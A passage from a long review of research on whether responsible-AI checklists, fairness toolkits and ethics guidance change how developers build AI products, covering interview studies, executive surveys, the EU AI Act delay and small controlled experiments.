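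Company researchers have also run smaller trials, which tell us less about products. In a Microsoft study, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), 49 design practitioners checked 18 guidelines against 20 popular products. This tested whether the guidelines applied to existing products, not whether they would change new ones. Two Nokia studies provide evidence of awareness rather than of changes to products. In *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024), 14 employees of a large technology company tried an interactive tool containing 22 guidelines. The employees said it encouraged them to think about ethics early in development. In *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 17 early-career researchers, all but one of them students, took part in workshops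 on two toolkits, one of them Nokia's. The researchers who ran the workshops found that examples and open-ended prompts helped participants understand the values involved.

### Asking people and watching them

Interviews are good at uncovering reasons, obstacles and workarounds. A finished product wouldn't show that its designer never had the chance to question the use of AI, or that a colleague had hidden the fairness questions inside a privacy form.

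The interviews are much less useful for showing whether a document changed a product. The design manager may be right that the guidebook led the team to give users more control, but a good design team might have done so anyway. People can misremember why they made a decision, and few want to tell a researcher that they ignored advice on ethics. More interviews of the same kind would not solve this, because they include no comparison team or dated record of changes. The samples are also small, and the researchers found many participants through personal contacts, so the studies cannot show how common any practice is.

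Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching people work. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues did this in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), with 11 practitioners who had met fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. The researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon and Cambridge and were partly funded by a US government programme run with Amazon. They gave each participant about 650 records of Portuguese secondary-school students and asked for a model to help teachers decide who needed extra tutoring. Participants built the model before an hour-long interview. During the interview, they explored Fairlearn, which Microsoft first developed, and IBM's AI Fairness 360, then chose one and tried to apply it while thinking aloud.

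Nine of the 11 treated sex as a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes. This often fails because other information in the records may reveal much the same thing. None of the seven considered that possibility. The Deon user's team avoided this mistake by discussing early on why it might need such data.

The toolkits also influenced what participants built, though not necessarily in ways that made it fairer. Of the seven who had planned to predict a number, such as a student's grade, five switched to sorting students into categories because the toolkits gave more support for that kind of model. The change could matter to a school with 30 tutoring places, which might prefer a ranking of students to a list of 80 labelled "needs help". Only two participants in the study objected to changing the problem to suit the software.

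When writing code, most participants copied examples from the documentation. Only one tried to reason about how the choice of fairness measure or sensitive attribute would affect the students. The one-hour limit probably encouraged copying, but participants said they worked under similar pressure in their jobs. In an accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the relevant question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

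These participants were using unfamiliar software on an artificial task, without the education and legal experts whom several wanted to consult. An experienced team might do better. Deng and colleagues had no group working without a toolkit, so they could not tell whether the toolkits helped or hurt overall, and they called for longer studies inside companies. But their method revealed mistakes that ordinary interviews would probably have missed, because a participant who wrongly thinks that deleting a column has made a model fair will report success.

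Developers' experience seems to affect how they use toolkits. Balayn and colleagues studied fairness toolkits in 2023 because they were concerned about "checkbox culture", or treating a completed step as proof that the problem is solved. Constantinides and colleagues summarise the study as finding that experienced developers often go beyond what a toolkit offers, while less experienced ones use only a few of its measures and methods. If this is typical, less experienced developers are likely to benefit least from toolkits, even though they need the most help.

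### Responsibility elsewhere in the supply chain

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022), the latter of whom worked at Intel, interviewed 27 people who built AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many of the engineers doubted that they could foresee possible harms or do something about them. Checklist items about harms rely on people being able to do both. The study explored how engineers responded to the kinds of questions that checklists contain, but did not test a particular checklist.

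Participants tended to place responsibility with someone else. One, whose work was far from any finished product, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. He did not see how he could stop a buyer from using the pipe for gun barrels. Another had built a demonstration of machine translation from existing components. He knew that its output could be biased but thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was much closer to the users, but he was content to let programme managers deal with them while he concentrated on the code.

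Widder and Nafus trace this attitude largely to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that engineers can build without knowing how the other parts work. Modularity lets large groups work quickly. But harm often depends on how the parts are combined and used, and an engineer responsible for one part can truthfully say that their combination and use are not part of the job.

The same division of labour caused trouble when companies required ethics paperwork. One participant had to complete a privacy questionnaire with questions about secure storage that only the IT department could answer. A user researcher thought he should help with an ethics assessment because he talked to customers, but engineers filled it in and it was not his role. Some teams passed the work to contractors, one of whom wrote the first model card for an assessment. Engineers saw little prestige in these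 tasks, which could take a surprising amount of time.

Teams sometimes needed these documents to get internal approval to release code. A release review can therefore ensure that a model card exists without ensuring that anyone on the team has thought about its contents. This resembles the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described, although the interviews show it only in some teams and do not show how often it happens.

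Participants did sometimes act to prevent harm. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a tool for identifying people. A team building a body scanner scanned its own members, discussed how it felt, and changed the design after trials with users. Another participant watched a client's videos of garment workers who worked from six in the morning to nine at night. The client wanted to track the workers' movements, and the participant feared the system would penalise them for taking breaks. Her team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest.

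Widder and Nafus do not attribute any of these decisions to a checklist. In the last two cases, people acted after seeing the data or experiencing the product themselves. This suggests that checklists could be improved by including items that require direct experience. "Watch an hour of the training footage" might do more than "consider potential harms to workers", because the engineer sees something specific and can't as easily answer the item without doing it.

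When customers build on another company's model, the business arrangement includes a division of responsibility. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) describe many AI products as built from networks of outsourced models, data and tools. They argue that these networks lack modularity, which would mean engineers are wrong to assume that each company can look after its own part and leave the rest to others.

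The interviews contain only scattered evidence about vendors' customers. Most participants in the 2024 checklist study worked at large technology companies, and all the interviews described here predate the models that customers use in late 2026. The cloud architect in that study gave a secondhand account of the client companies they advised. The architect said that clients' executives cared about responsible AI, while middle managers and many young data scientists cared more about performance scores. The architect also said that clients liked templates they could add to their existing methods.

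In the 2020 workshops, people from start-ups said a checklist could suggest useful questions, but they had no formal process for any part of software development. The advice to fit a checklist into existing reviews is of little use to such companies. Consultants said they did not know how to deal with unfairness in datasets they did not control, or how to monitor a system after handing it to a client.

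Madaio and colleagues expect large pretrained models to leave more of this work to the companies that build on them, which often know little about the models' training data. The team at the property website can count invented balconies in its own listings, but it can't inspect the text that taught the model to associate certain districts with "young professionals". When a checklist item asks about training data, the team can only repeat the vendor's model card, which a contractor may have written because nobody else wanted to do it.

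## Surveys and reviews of practice from 2019 to 2026

Academics have combined many small studies, and consultancies have surveyed executives, to find out how common these practices are and whether they are spreading. Both report that companies take responsible AI more seriously than in 2019, but their evidence comes almost entirely from asking people.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases, pairing topics such as fairness and safety with methods such as interviews and surveys. They also checked the first 300 results of each search in databases covering other fields, such as PubMed. They then followed citations forwards and backwards until they found no new papers. Two of the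 nine researchers took structured notes on the papers and grouped the notes into themes. The other seven tried out the themes on a few papers, and then the whole group revised them.

Researchers used interviews in 106 of the papers, with 27 participants on average, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks them questions, and only two used controlled experiments. The reviewers excluded papers that tested a tool without studying practitioners, so they gathered much evidence about awareness, use and process but were unlikely to find any about products. For example, they would have excluded a comparison of an application's error rates before and after its team adopted a checklist, unless the researchers had also studied the team.

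### Signs of change

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and some believed it raised no such issues. Those who tested for fairness often did so because one colleague cared or because the company had just been publicly embarrassed. Most participants in early toolkit studies knew little about the toolkits. Among studies from 2023 onward, Deng and colleagues found more in which practitioners already used toolkits and adapted them to their own products. Some companies had dedicated fairness-testing pipelines, and in a few cases good documentation counted towards an employee's performance targets.

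The reviewers also cite a 2024 study by Akbar and colleagues in which organisations had moved from voluntary guidelines to mandatory compliance checklists and internal audits. Other researchers described companies that set risk thresholds an AI tool had to meet before release. A mandatory checklist changes the development process, at least on paper, and a threshold could change the product if someone enforces it.

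However, part of the contrast between early and late studies comes from how researchers chose their participants. The reviewers cite the 2022 toolkit study by Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues as evidence that practitioners were unfamiliar with toolkits, but it included only people who had never used one. They count the study of Google's guidebook as a sign of adoption, but all its participants had been chosen because they had used the guidebook. They also treat Microsoft's two checklist studies as a before-and-after comparison, although participants in the first were still helping to write the checklist and those in the second customised it at the researchers' request. These studies would have suggested a rise in use even if there had been none.

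Of the 161 papers, 54 date from 2022 or earlier and 107 from 2023 or later, so a search would find more examples of companies using toolkits in the later group even if the share of such companies had stayed the same.

The trend may also not extend far beyond the United States and Europe, since only nine papers included participants from Asia. The reviewers state in one place that about 80% of the papers included participants from the United States and in another that 38% recruited there. They also note that most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and that it is unclear how well the findings apply to generative AI. This uncertainty matters for customers who build on a vendor's language model, because they often cannot see how the vendor made it.

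Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. Microsoft publishes a fairness checklist and first developed one of the toolkits whose adoption the reviewers describe. All nine had written papers that met the criteria for inclusion. Their review does not flatter the industry, but they had to judge which studies count as progress while having a stake in the answer.

Interviewing the same people twice avoids the recruitment problem. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) drew on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, 26 practitioners took part in both rounds and saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, regardless of their own experience of such work.

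Interviewing the same 26 people twice gives better evidence of growing awareness than comparing two unrelated samples. But by the second round they were three years further into their careers, ChatGPT had come out, and people who had left the field were probably harder to interview again. Vaast was also studying how developers deal with choices for which there are reasonable arguments on both sides, not how they use checklists. The interviews make it more likely that attitudes in the industry changed, but they don't show that any vendor's document contributed.

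Formal structures have also plausibly become more common. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners and described company-wide frameworks and evaluation before problems arise as emerging but not yet widespread. Later researchers found such practices at a number of companies, but the size of any increase is unknown.

### Obstacles that persisted

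The obstacles look much the same throughout the period. In more than 120 of the 161 papers, researchers mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. In more than 120, they found that practitioners, including some whose job was responsible AI, lacked expertise or training. In more than 100, they described the available guidance, policies or tools as too abstract to apply to real products. Vendors wrote checklists partly to solve this problem, but practitioners still raised it in 2025.

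A paper that mentions a lack of support in passing counts as much in these totals as one that investigated it, so the totals do not represent 120 separate measurements. Employees in most departments would also say that they need more time and staff, but the complaints here are often specific. Practitioners described managers who resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and evaluations that stayed superficial because the product team had set the schedule. Some feared that their own processes were turning into box-ticking for lack of resources. The problem was worse at start-ups, where a team may see the value of a bias test and still put the company's survival first.

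Rakova and colleagues help explain why a good checklist might have little effect in such companies. Their interviewees most often struggled with a lack of accountability for the work, teams that misjudged the trade-offs with performance, incentives that rewarded other goals, and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. A checklist can help with the trade-offs, as AWS's lens tries to do, but it cannot change incentives such as whom a company promotes. Participants in a workshop that the researchers held at a machine learning conference proposed a stronger measure, giving people at several levels of the organisation the power to veto, which would support a release review in a way that a list of questions cannot.

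Even people hired to work on AI ethics may have little power. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) describes the mandate and decision-making power of AI ethics teams as precarious. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that technology companies reorganised their teams so often that ethics staff lost the knowledge and relationships they relied on. Raising a concern then became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. After a reorganisation, for example, an ethics specialist may have to persuade a new product manager to run a test that the previous one had already agreed to.

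Formal requirements do not necessarily solve this. In finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, the reviewers found that organisations often required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the expertise or support to do it. This looks like the symbolic compliance that Edelman described among American employers, and Deng and colleagues make the same comparison. They suggest only that the pattern "may already be emerging" in responsible AI, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

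### What executives report

Surveys of executives cover far more companies than the interviews do, but in less depth. The consultancy BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review surveyed 1,221 people in 70 countries in 2025. Of these, 85% said their organisation was implementing responsible AI, whereas 52% had a programme in place in 2022. The share with a fully mature framework rose from 16% to 25%.

The first increase is large, but it compares "implementing" a programme with having one "in place", and a company could be implementing a programme that is not yet in place. The samples also differ. BCG (2022) surveyed 1,093 executives in 96 countries, all from organisations with more than $100 million in annual revenue. If all these percentages refer to the full samples, mature frameworks made up about 31% of programmes in 2022 and 29% in 2025. That would mean many more companies started programmes,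 but a programme was no more likely to be mature. BCG similarly concluded that policies and training spread quickly, while testing and evaluation were often underdeveloped or missing.

In another survey, of senior executives at 1,034 large organisations, BCG found that many organisations that believed they had fully put responsible AI into practice had overestimated their progress. BCG has a commercial interest in finding such gaps because it sells advice and software to close them. But the executives are biased towards overstating their progress, since few of them want to describe their own company as careless.

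Stanford University's annual AI Index contains similar figures. According to the 2026 edition, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. The most common obstacles were gaps in knowledge (59%), limited budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). The number of jobs devoted to AI governance grew by 17%. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that this figure comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, so the underlying data is not independent of the consulting industry.

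McKinsey also scores companies' maturity. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises the scale: at level 1 a company has developed basic practices, at level 2 it is integrating them, at level 3 all the necessary practices are in place, and at level 4 they are comprehensive and fully operational. The global average was 2.3 in 2025, up from the 2.0 that McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* gives for the previous round. A higher score means that executives report more practices, not that the practices caught more defects. According to the index's chapter on responsible AI, the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist.

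Bughin's *Doing versus saying* (2024) is the survey closest to the subject of vendor checklists, but also the hardest to interpret. Deng and colleagues describe it as a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, whose organisations struggled to apply guidelines from major technology companies because the guidelines did not match particular stages of development. According to Bughin's abstract, however, the study examined whether large firms carry out the AI governance rules they have announced themselves, and the abstract does not mention technology companies' guidelines. The survey is therefore weak evidence about vendor documents. The reported mismatch would also be a poor description of some of these documents, because Microsoft's fairness checklist and AWS's lens both follow the stages of development.

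Bughin's evidence about decoupling is more useful. Few of the firms surveyed had put responsible AI into practice extensively. *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (Bughin, 2023) reports figures from what may be the same survey, carried out with an unnamed consultancy at more than 1,500 large companies in ten countries. About 80% had launched some form of trustworthy AI, but the average company used four of the ten listed practices, and 2% used all ten. Technology companies were not ahead of other sectors.

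Other surveys also find that principles are more common than controls. EY (2025), another consultancy, found that most firms had responsible AI principles but on average had strong controls in only three of nine areas. Of the executives EY surveyed, 23% were concerned about organisations failing to comply with AI policies and regulations, compared with 52% of consumers. The AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with UNESCO, has data on 2,972 companies. Its report *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) finds that companies often experiment with AI faster than they set up formal arrangements for accountability, training and oversight. This similar finding makes it less likely that the consultancies invented the gap to find clients.

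The wording of a survey question can make it hard to identify companies that are not trying to put responsible AI into practice. PwC (2025) asked 310 American business leaders, "What are the biggest barriers your organization faces in operationalizing responsible AI". They could choose up to three answers, including difficulty in turning principles into processes, resistance to change, limited budgets and unclear ownership. The question assumes that the organisation wants to put responsible AI into practice but faces obstacles. A company that had published principles only for show could choose limited budgets, and its answer would look the same as that of a company that had tried and run out of money.

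### What moves budgets

Deng and colleagues collected the arguments that practitioners say persuade managers to fund responsible AI work. One of the strongest is that the work is necessary for operating in a regulated market. Managers accept this more easily than an appeal to ethics, especially if the company already has a large legal department. A law can help before it takes effect, because companies start writing policies and hiring staff when they expect one.

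The findings on privacy offer some support for the idea that enforceable law directs attention. Privacy came first in all four surveys in which practitioners ranked their concerns, and European practitioners often traced their awareness of it to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Fairness and transparency, which had less law behind them, ranked differently from survey to survey. These rankings don't show how much companies spent on each concern.

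Customer demand works more directly. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers visibly wanted more transparent systems. A sales manager who has lost a contract over a missing test report can estimate how much money the test is worth. Reputation is a vaguer argument because the benefit comes later and a company can get some of it by publishing principles. This distinction fits Bughin's results, in which social pressure was associated with designing responsible AI policies and competitive pressure with carrying them out.

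The evidence on whether responsible AI pays is mixed. Accenture, which sells consulting, found that 49% of its respondents saw responsible AI as a key contributor to growth in AI revenue. Bughin found no visible correlation between responsible AI and the return on AI investment. A practitioner who wins a budget by promising higher profits may therefore have trouble defending it the following year.

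In BCG's survey, 87% of respondents said internal entities mainly held their organisation accountable for its use of AI, and only 7.5% named external regulators. Although this seems to contradict the emphasis on regulation, the internal answers could still reflect outside pressure, because the question didn't cover why those entities acted. A board that demands tests because it fears a fine would count as internal, and BCG even gives customer feedback as an example of an internal source.

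In the AI Index, the share of organisations reporting that no regulation influenced their responsible AI practices fell from 17% to 12%. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* (2026), 36% named the ISO/IEC 42001 standard as an influence and 33% named a risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, though neither is a law. AWS cites ISO/IEC 42001 in its lens, so a company preparing for an audit against the standard has a practical reason to use the lens, although it may mainly want the records.

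### The EU's delay

The EU AI Act was supposed to supply much of the regulatory pressure. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight and documentation, and most of these were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

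If practitioners are right about what persuades companies to fund responsible AI work, the delay weakens one of their best arguments. For example, in the spring of 2026, the compliance officer at a company that sells software for ranking job applicants could tell the finance director that fairness tests had to be ready by August. By the autumn, the finance director could reply that the tests could wait for next year's budget. The delay may also make companies doubt the new dates, and many already named regulatory uncertainty as an obstacle.

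The effect could be smaller than this suggests. Companies that have hired staff and set up reviews may keep them. The GDPR and Anthropic's requirement of human review for certain decisions still apply, and a business customer can demand test results whatever the EU does. The delay probably changes nothing for the property website, because writing descriptions of flats is not a high-risk use. If companies were preparing mainly by producing documents, as Edelman's theory would predict, a pause in that work would do the public little harm. Some companies might use the extra time to build better tests.

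The delay mainly affects customers and other companies with high-risk applications. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, so the largest vendors already have obligations, while many of the companies building on their models can wait. Vendors may keep improving their guidance while customers have less reason to follow it.

The review's literature search and the 2025 surveys predate the amendment. Later surveys could measure its effect by comparing companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe with similar companies that do not. If only the first group cut back on testing in 2027, the old deadline was probably much of the reason they were testing.

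## Experiments that compare developers with and without guidance

Experiments that randomly assign developers to work with or without guidance provide the comparison group that interviews and surveys lack. Such experiments are scarce (the review of 161 papers found two controlled experiments), and most test something other than a vendor's checklist, such as a professional code or a set of stories. They also tend to last about an hour.

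### Eleven scenarios and a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran the experiment that Hagendorff cited against ethical guidelines, and reported it in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half the participants that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

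All the participants then read 11 scenarios and, for each, chose between two courses of action or said they were unsure. In one, a developer could copy work data to a personal drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Another resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software kept a car's emissions within legal limits only when it detected an inspection.

The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario, among either students or professionals. In the Volkswagen scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

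The headline of NC State's 2018 press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, goes further than the data. Both groups had heard that ethics mattered to their employer, so the experiment tested only what the text of the code adds to that message. Some scenarios left little room for improvement. For example, nearly all the students would have stayed late at the office with or without the code. The groups were also small. In a scenario about collecting user data, 28% of the students with the code chose one option, compared with 44% of those without it, and even that gap was not statistically significant. Because none of the eleven scenarios showed a clear difference, a large effect is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

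Hypothetical choices are also an unrealistic test of a code of ethics, because nobody in the study had a deadline or a manager to disappoint. Participants answered the questionnaire alone, so it could not show whether a code helps employees to object at work. Earlier studies of simulated decisions in other fields had mixed results. Several found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, and others found no effect. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that reading principles improves a developer's private judgement, but it is weaker evidence about checklists, which set out particular steps.

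In a more encouraging incidental finding, none of the 19 students who afterwards mentioned the real Volkswagen scandal would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = 0.013). This comparison was not randomized, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, McNamara and colleagues reasonably suggested that developers might respond better to examples of consequences than to principles.

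### The instruction to look

A checklist signals to developers that a subject matters and lists what to examine. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) separated these two functions in an online experiment on code review, in which developers read a colleague's code for faults before it goes into the product. The code was 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website, with two planted security flaws. It wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

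The researchers randomly divided 150 participants into four groups. One group got no special instructions. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security problems. Of these three, one got no checklist, one got a 22-item checklist adapted from one by the security foundation OWASP, and one got a list of seven items, all relevant to this code.

| Group | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
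|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Told to look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| Told to look, with 22 items | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Told to look, with 7 tailored items | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Developers found 12% of the planted flaws without the instruction and 54% with it. Braz and colleagues described this as an eightfold increase in the odds of finding a flaw. Neither checklist raised detection significantly further, although the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit.

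Even so, 32 of the 76 developers who had a checklist said it had helped them. One had overlooked the logged data until a checklist item prompted another look. These developers may be right about their own reviews, but the average suggests that many would have found the flaws anyway, or that the checklist distracted others. If the researchers had interviewed only the developers with checklists, as Google did with users of its guidebook, they could reasonably have reported that the checklists worked.

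Developers' lack of knowledge also limited how much a checklist helped. Most developers who had a checklist and missed the MD5 flaw said they had not known enough, and one had thought MD5 was a good choice. A checklist item about whether the encryption is strong enough does not help a developer who wrongly believes it is.

No group received a checklist without also being told to look for security problems, so the experiment does not show that checklists are useless. A list of security questions prompts developers to look for such problems, which might help a team a lot if nobody has told them to look. But a one-line request from a manager might help as much, at least for a task as small as 160 lines of code. A list may be more useful over a project of several months, when people have more to forget.

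### Who notices a harm

Security flaws usually have a definite location, but harms to people depend on how someone uses a product. For a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine learning practitioners, eight of them students, a jewellery chain's plan to use facial recognition to detect repeat offenders and "suspicious behaviour". They also received 171 sample photographs, mostly of white people and mostly of men. Eleven participants, chosen at random, were also given a datasheet describing the photographs. Everyone spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud about how to proceed.

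Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of datasheets about 15% of the time even if they had no effect. The datasheet also stated that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source, so the experiment partly measured whether people mention a problem after reading about it.

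One engineer joked through much of the datasheet that its contents did not matter. After reading that no one had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs, the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," and began to think beyond the technical task. But the 12 people without a datasheet needed only a few questions to name an ethical or legal issue. All of them had done so by the end of the interview, which finished by asking about such issues. Boyd concluded that simply asking engineers about ethics might help a good deal, which fits the result on security reviews.

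*Farsight* (2024) comes closest to testing a vendor's own document. Farsight is a tool for people who build AI applications by writing prompts. It shows them reports of past AI failures and uses a language model to suggest who might use or misuse the application and whom it might harm. For comparison, the researchers made a static guide from an academic list of 20 kinds of harm and Microsoft's Harm Modeling practice, which is a set of steps and questions for anticipating harm.

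A study of Farsight recruited 42 people at Google and gave 14 of them Farsight, 14 a simpler version and 14 a guide. Participants first spent ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser. They then used their assigned aid on a program that detects abusive text, and finally listed harms from an article summariser with no aid. People who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms than they had at the start, and those who had used the simpler version named 3.00 more. Both effects were very large, at 1.21 and 1.27 times the typical spread between people. People who had used the guide named 0.14 fewer harms.

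This result counts against the guide, with some qualifications. The researchers tested whether each group had changed, but not whether the groups changed by different amounts. Three people named fewer harms after using the guide, perhaps because it had tired them, which lowered the average. Others said it gave them a "mental checklist", and some thought more about under-represented groups. So the guide may have changed how people thought without increasing the number of harms they named.

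A longer list of harms is not necessarily better. Four of the study's authors and three other raters scored how likely and severe each harm was, without knowing which aid the participant had used. The average scores did not change significantly, but the raters agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, so a change in quality would have been hard to detect from their scores.

People who sign up for a study of responsible AI may already care about it. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general and screened out volunteers with a strong interest in responsible AI. They had watched data scientists at a partner company complete required activities with minimal effort. In their experiment, 29 participants used a tool modelled on Microsoft's impact assessment guide to list possible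 harms from a system in their own work.

Everyone did the first task without help. For the second, one group saw stories of harm that a language model had written from a simple prompt, while the other saw stories written to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one of the latter, maintenance software keeps delaying repairs to an office building's accessible lift because few people use it, until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

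The group with plain stories spent 7.5 minutes on the first task and 8.3 on the second. The group with vivid stories went from 5.4 minutes to 16.6. The type of story explained 60% of the variation in this relative increase that other measured factors did not explain. People also named an average of 1.38 new categories of harm after vivid stories, compared with 0.31 after plain ones.

The figure for categories is better evidence than the figure for time, because participants spent some of that time reading. One participant asked for three extra stories and spent 31 minutes on the task. The task without stories always came first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reading any story from the effect of practice, but practice does not explain the gap between the two groups. Vivid stories seemed to make the most difference to people who had not previously cared about responsible AI.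 One participant, who worked on code generation, said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest," and recorded no harms in the first task. After reading the stories, this participant accepted that the system could be biased against code written by people who use languages other than English. The screening missed a few people who were already enthusiastic about responsible AI, and they engaged with both kinds of story.

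Vendor checklists are mostly like the plain stories, or even plainer. Adding vivid cases might therefore help, but Nahar and colleagues expect practitioners to grow numb to them with repetition. Dramatic stories could also distract from dull, common harms, such as a false claim that a flat has a balcony.

### From noticing to fixing

A developer who has noticed a problem still has to choose a remedy, win agreement for it, build it and check that it works. These steps can be short in code review, because a reviewer who recognises MD5 can often name a replacement in the same comment. By contrast, many of Boyd's participants worried about privacy and consent, but only two considered a specific remedy. Four thought of replacing the dataset, and all four had the datasheet.

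To address the shortage of dark-skinned faces, some participants proposed collecting more photographs, and two considered darkening the skin in photographs of white people. The one who had the datasheet dropped the idea after realising that facial features differ too, while the one without it looked for a way to automate the editing. That second engineer had noticed the bias, but might well have produced a system that was still biased, along with a record that the team had dealt with the problem.

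They also disagreed about what makes a dataset good. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, and others wanted it to match the population of the United States. Others wanted equal numbers from each group, or whatever mixture would make the system equally accurate for everyone. All of them could tick a checklist item that asks for "representative" data.

The later experiments provide little evidence about remedies. Some people who used Farsight volunteered ideas such as human review of the program's decisions or a way for people to appeal when it removed their posts, but nobody had to build these. Two months after their experiment, Nahar and colleagues asked participants what they had done since. Nine replied, including six from the group with vivid stories. Four of those six described changes at work, such as recruiting more diverse people when collecting data or checking data for safety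 before training on it. These self-reports from people who chose to answer show that such changes are possible, but they don't show that the stories usually lead to them.

One experiment did measure the product. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 AI engineers each develop an algorithm to predict people's math performance. They randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness and technical knowledge of AI ethics. They then compared 8.2 million predictions with the actual performance of 20,000 people, and randomly altered the inputs to see how the predictions changed.

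Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. A third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. If this holds more widely, a checklist that leads a team to get better data could improve the product more than one that only makes the team more concerned, at least where the team chooses its own data.

### Timing, specificity and compulsion

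These experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a company requires people to use guidance. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied compulsory use, but with a much weaker design. Five teams of Finnish students spent a ten-week course designing and prototyping futuristic products. They had to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for making ethical decisions. In group interviews afterwards, the researchers found that students had considered ethics and shown more responsibility, even though they had used the method only because they had to.

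Every team used RESOLVEDD, so the study had no comparison group. The students also had two lectures on the method and periodic help from the teachers, and they had to present the ethical issues on a poster, so they would have had something to say about ethics anyway. The study suggests that requiring people to use a method does not stop them from thinking, but it cannot show that RESOLVEDD made the prototypes better.

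| Study | When guidance arrived | How specific it was | Whether use was required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | Before the scenarios | General principles | Short version shown; full text optional | No significant difference |
| Braz and colleagues | During the review | General list, or one fitted to the code | Participants had to consider every item | No detectable gain beyond the instruction |
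| Boyd | During planning | Facts about one dataset | Optional; 10 of 11 opened it | 7 of 11 raised a problem, against 4 of 12 |
| *Farsight* | After a short prompt-writing task | Suggestions for that prompt, or a general guide | Assigned, but free to use as they liked | 2.42 or 3.00 more harms, against 0.14 fewer |
| Nahar and colleagues | During a harm assessment | Stories about the participant's own system | Part of the second task | 1.38 new categories, against 0.31 |
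| Vakkuri and Kemell | Throughout a course | General method | Compulsory | No comparison group |

The table doesn't establish that specific guidance works and general guidance fails, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Comparisons within a single study are safer. Farsight's suggestions about a particular prompt did better than a general guide, but they were also interactive and came from a language model. In the security experiment, tailoring the list to the code made no clear difference. The results may differ because each new suggestion can add to a list of harms, whereas a list of security items could at best lead reviewers to the same two flaws. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, both sets of stories concerned participants' own systems but only the vivid ones had much effect, so relevance alone was evidently not enough to hold people's attention.

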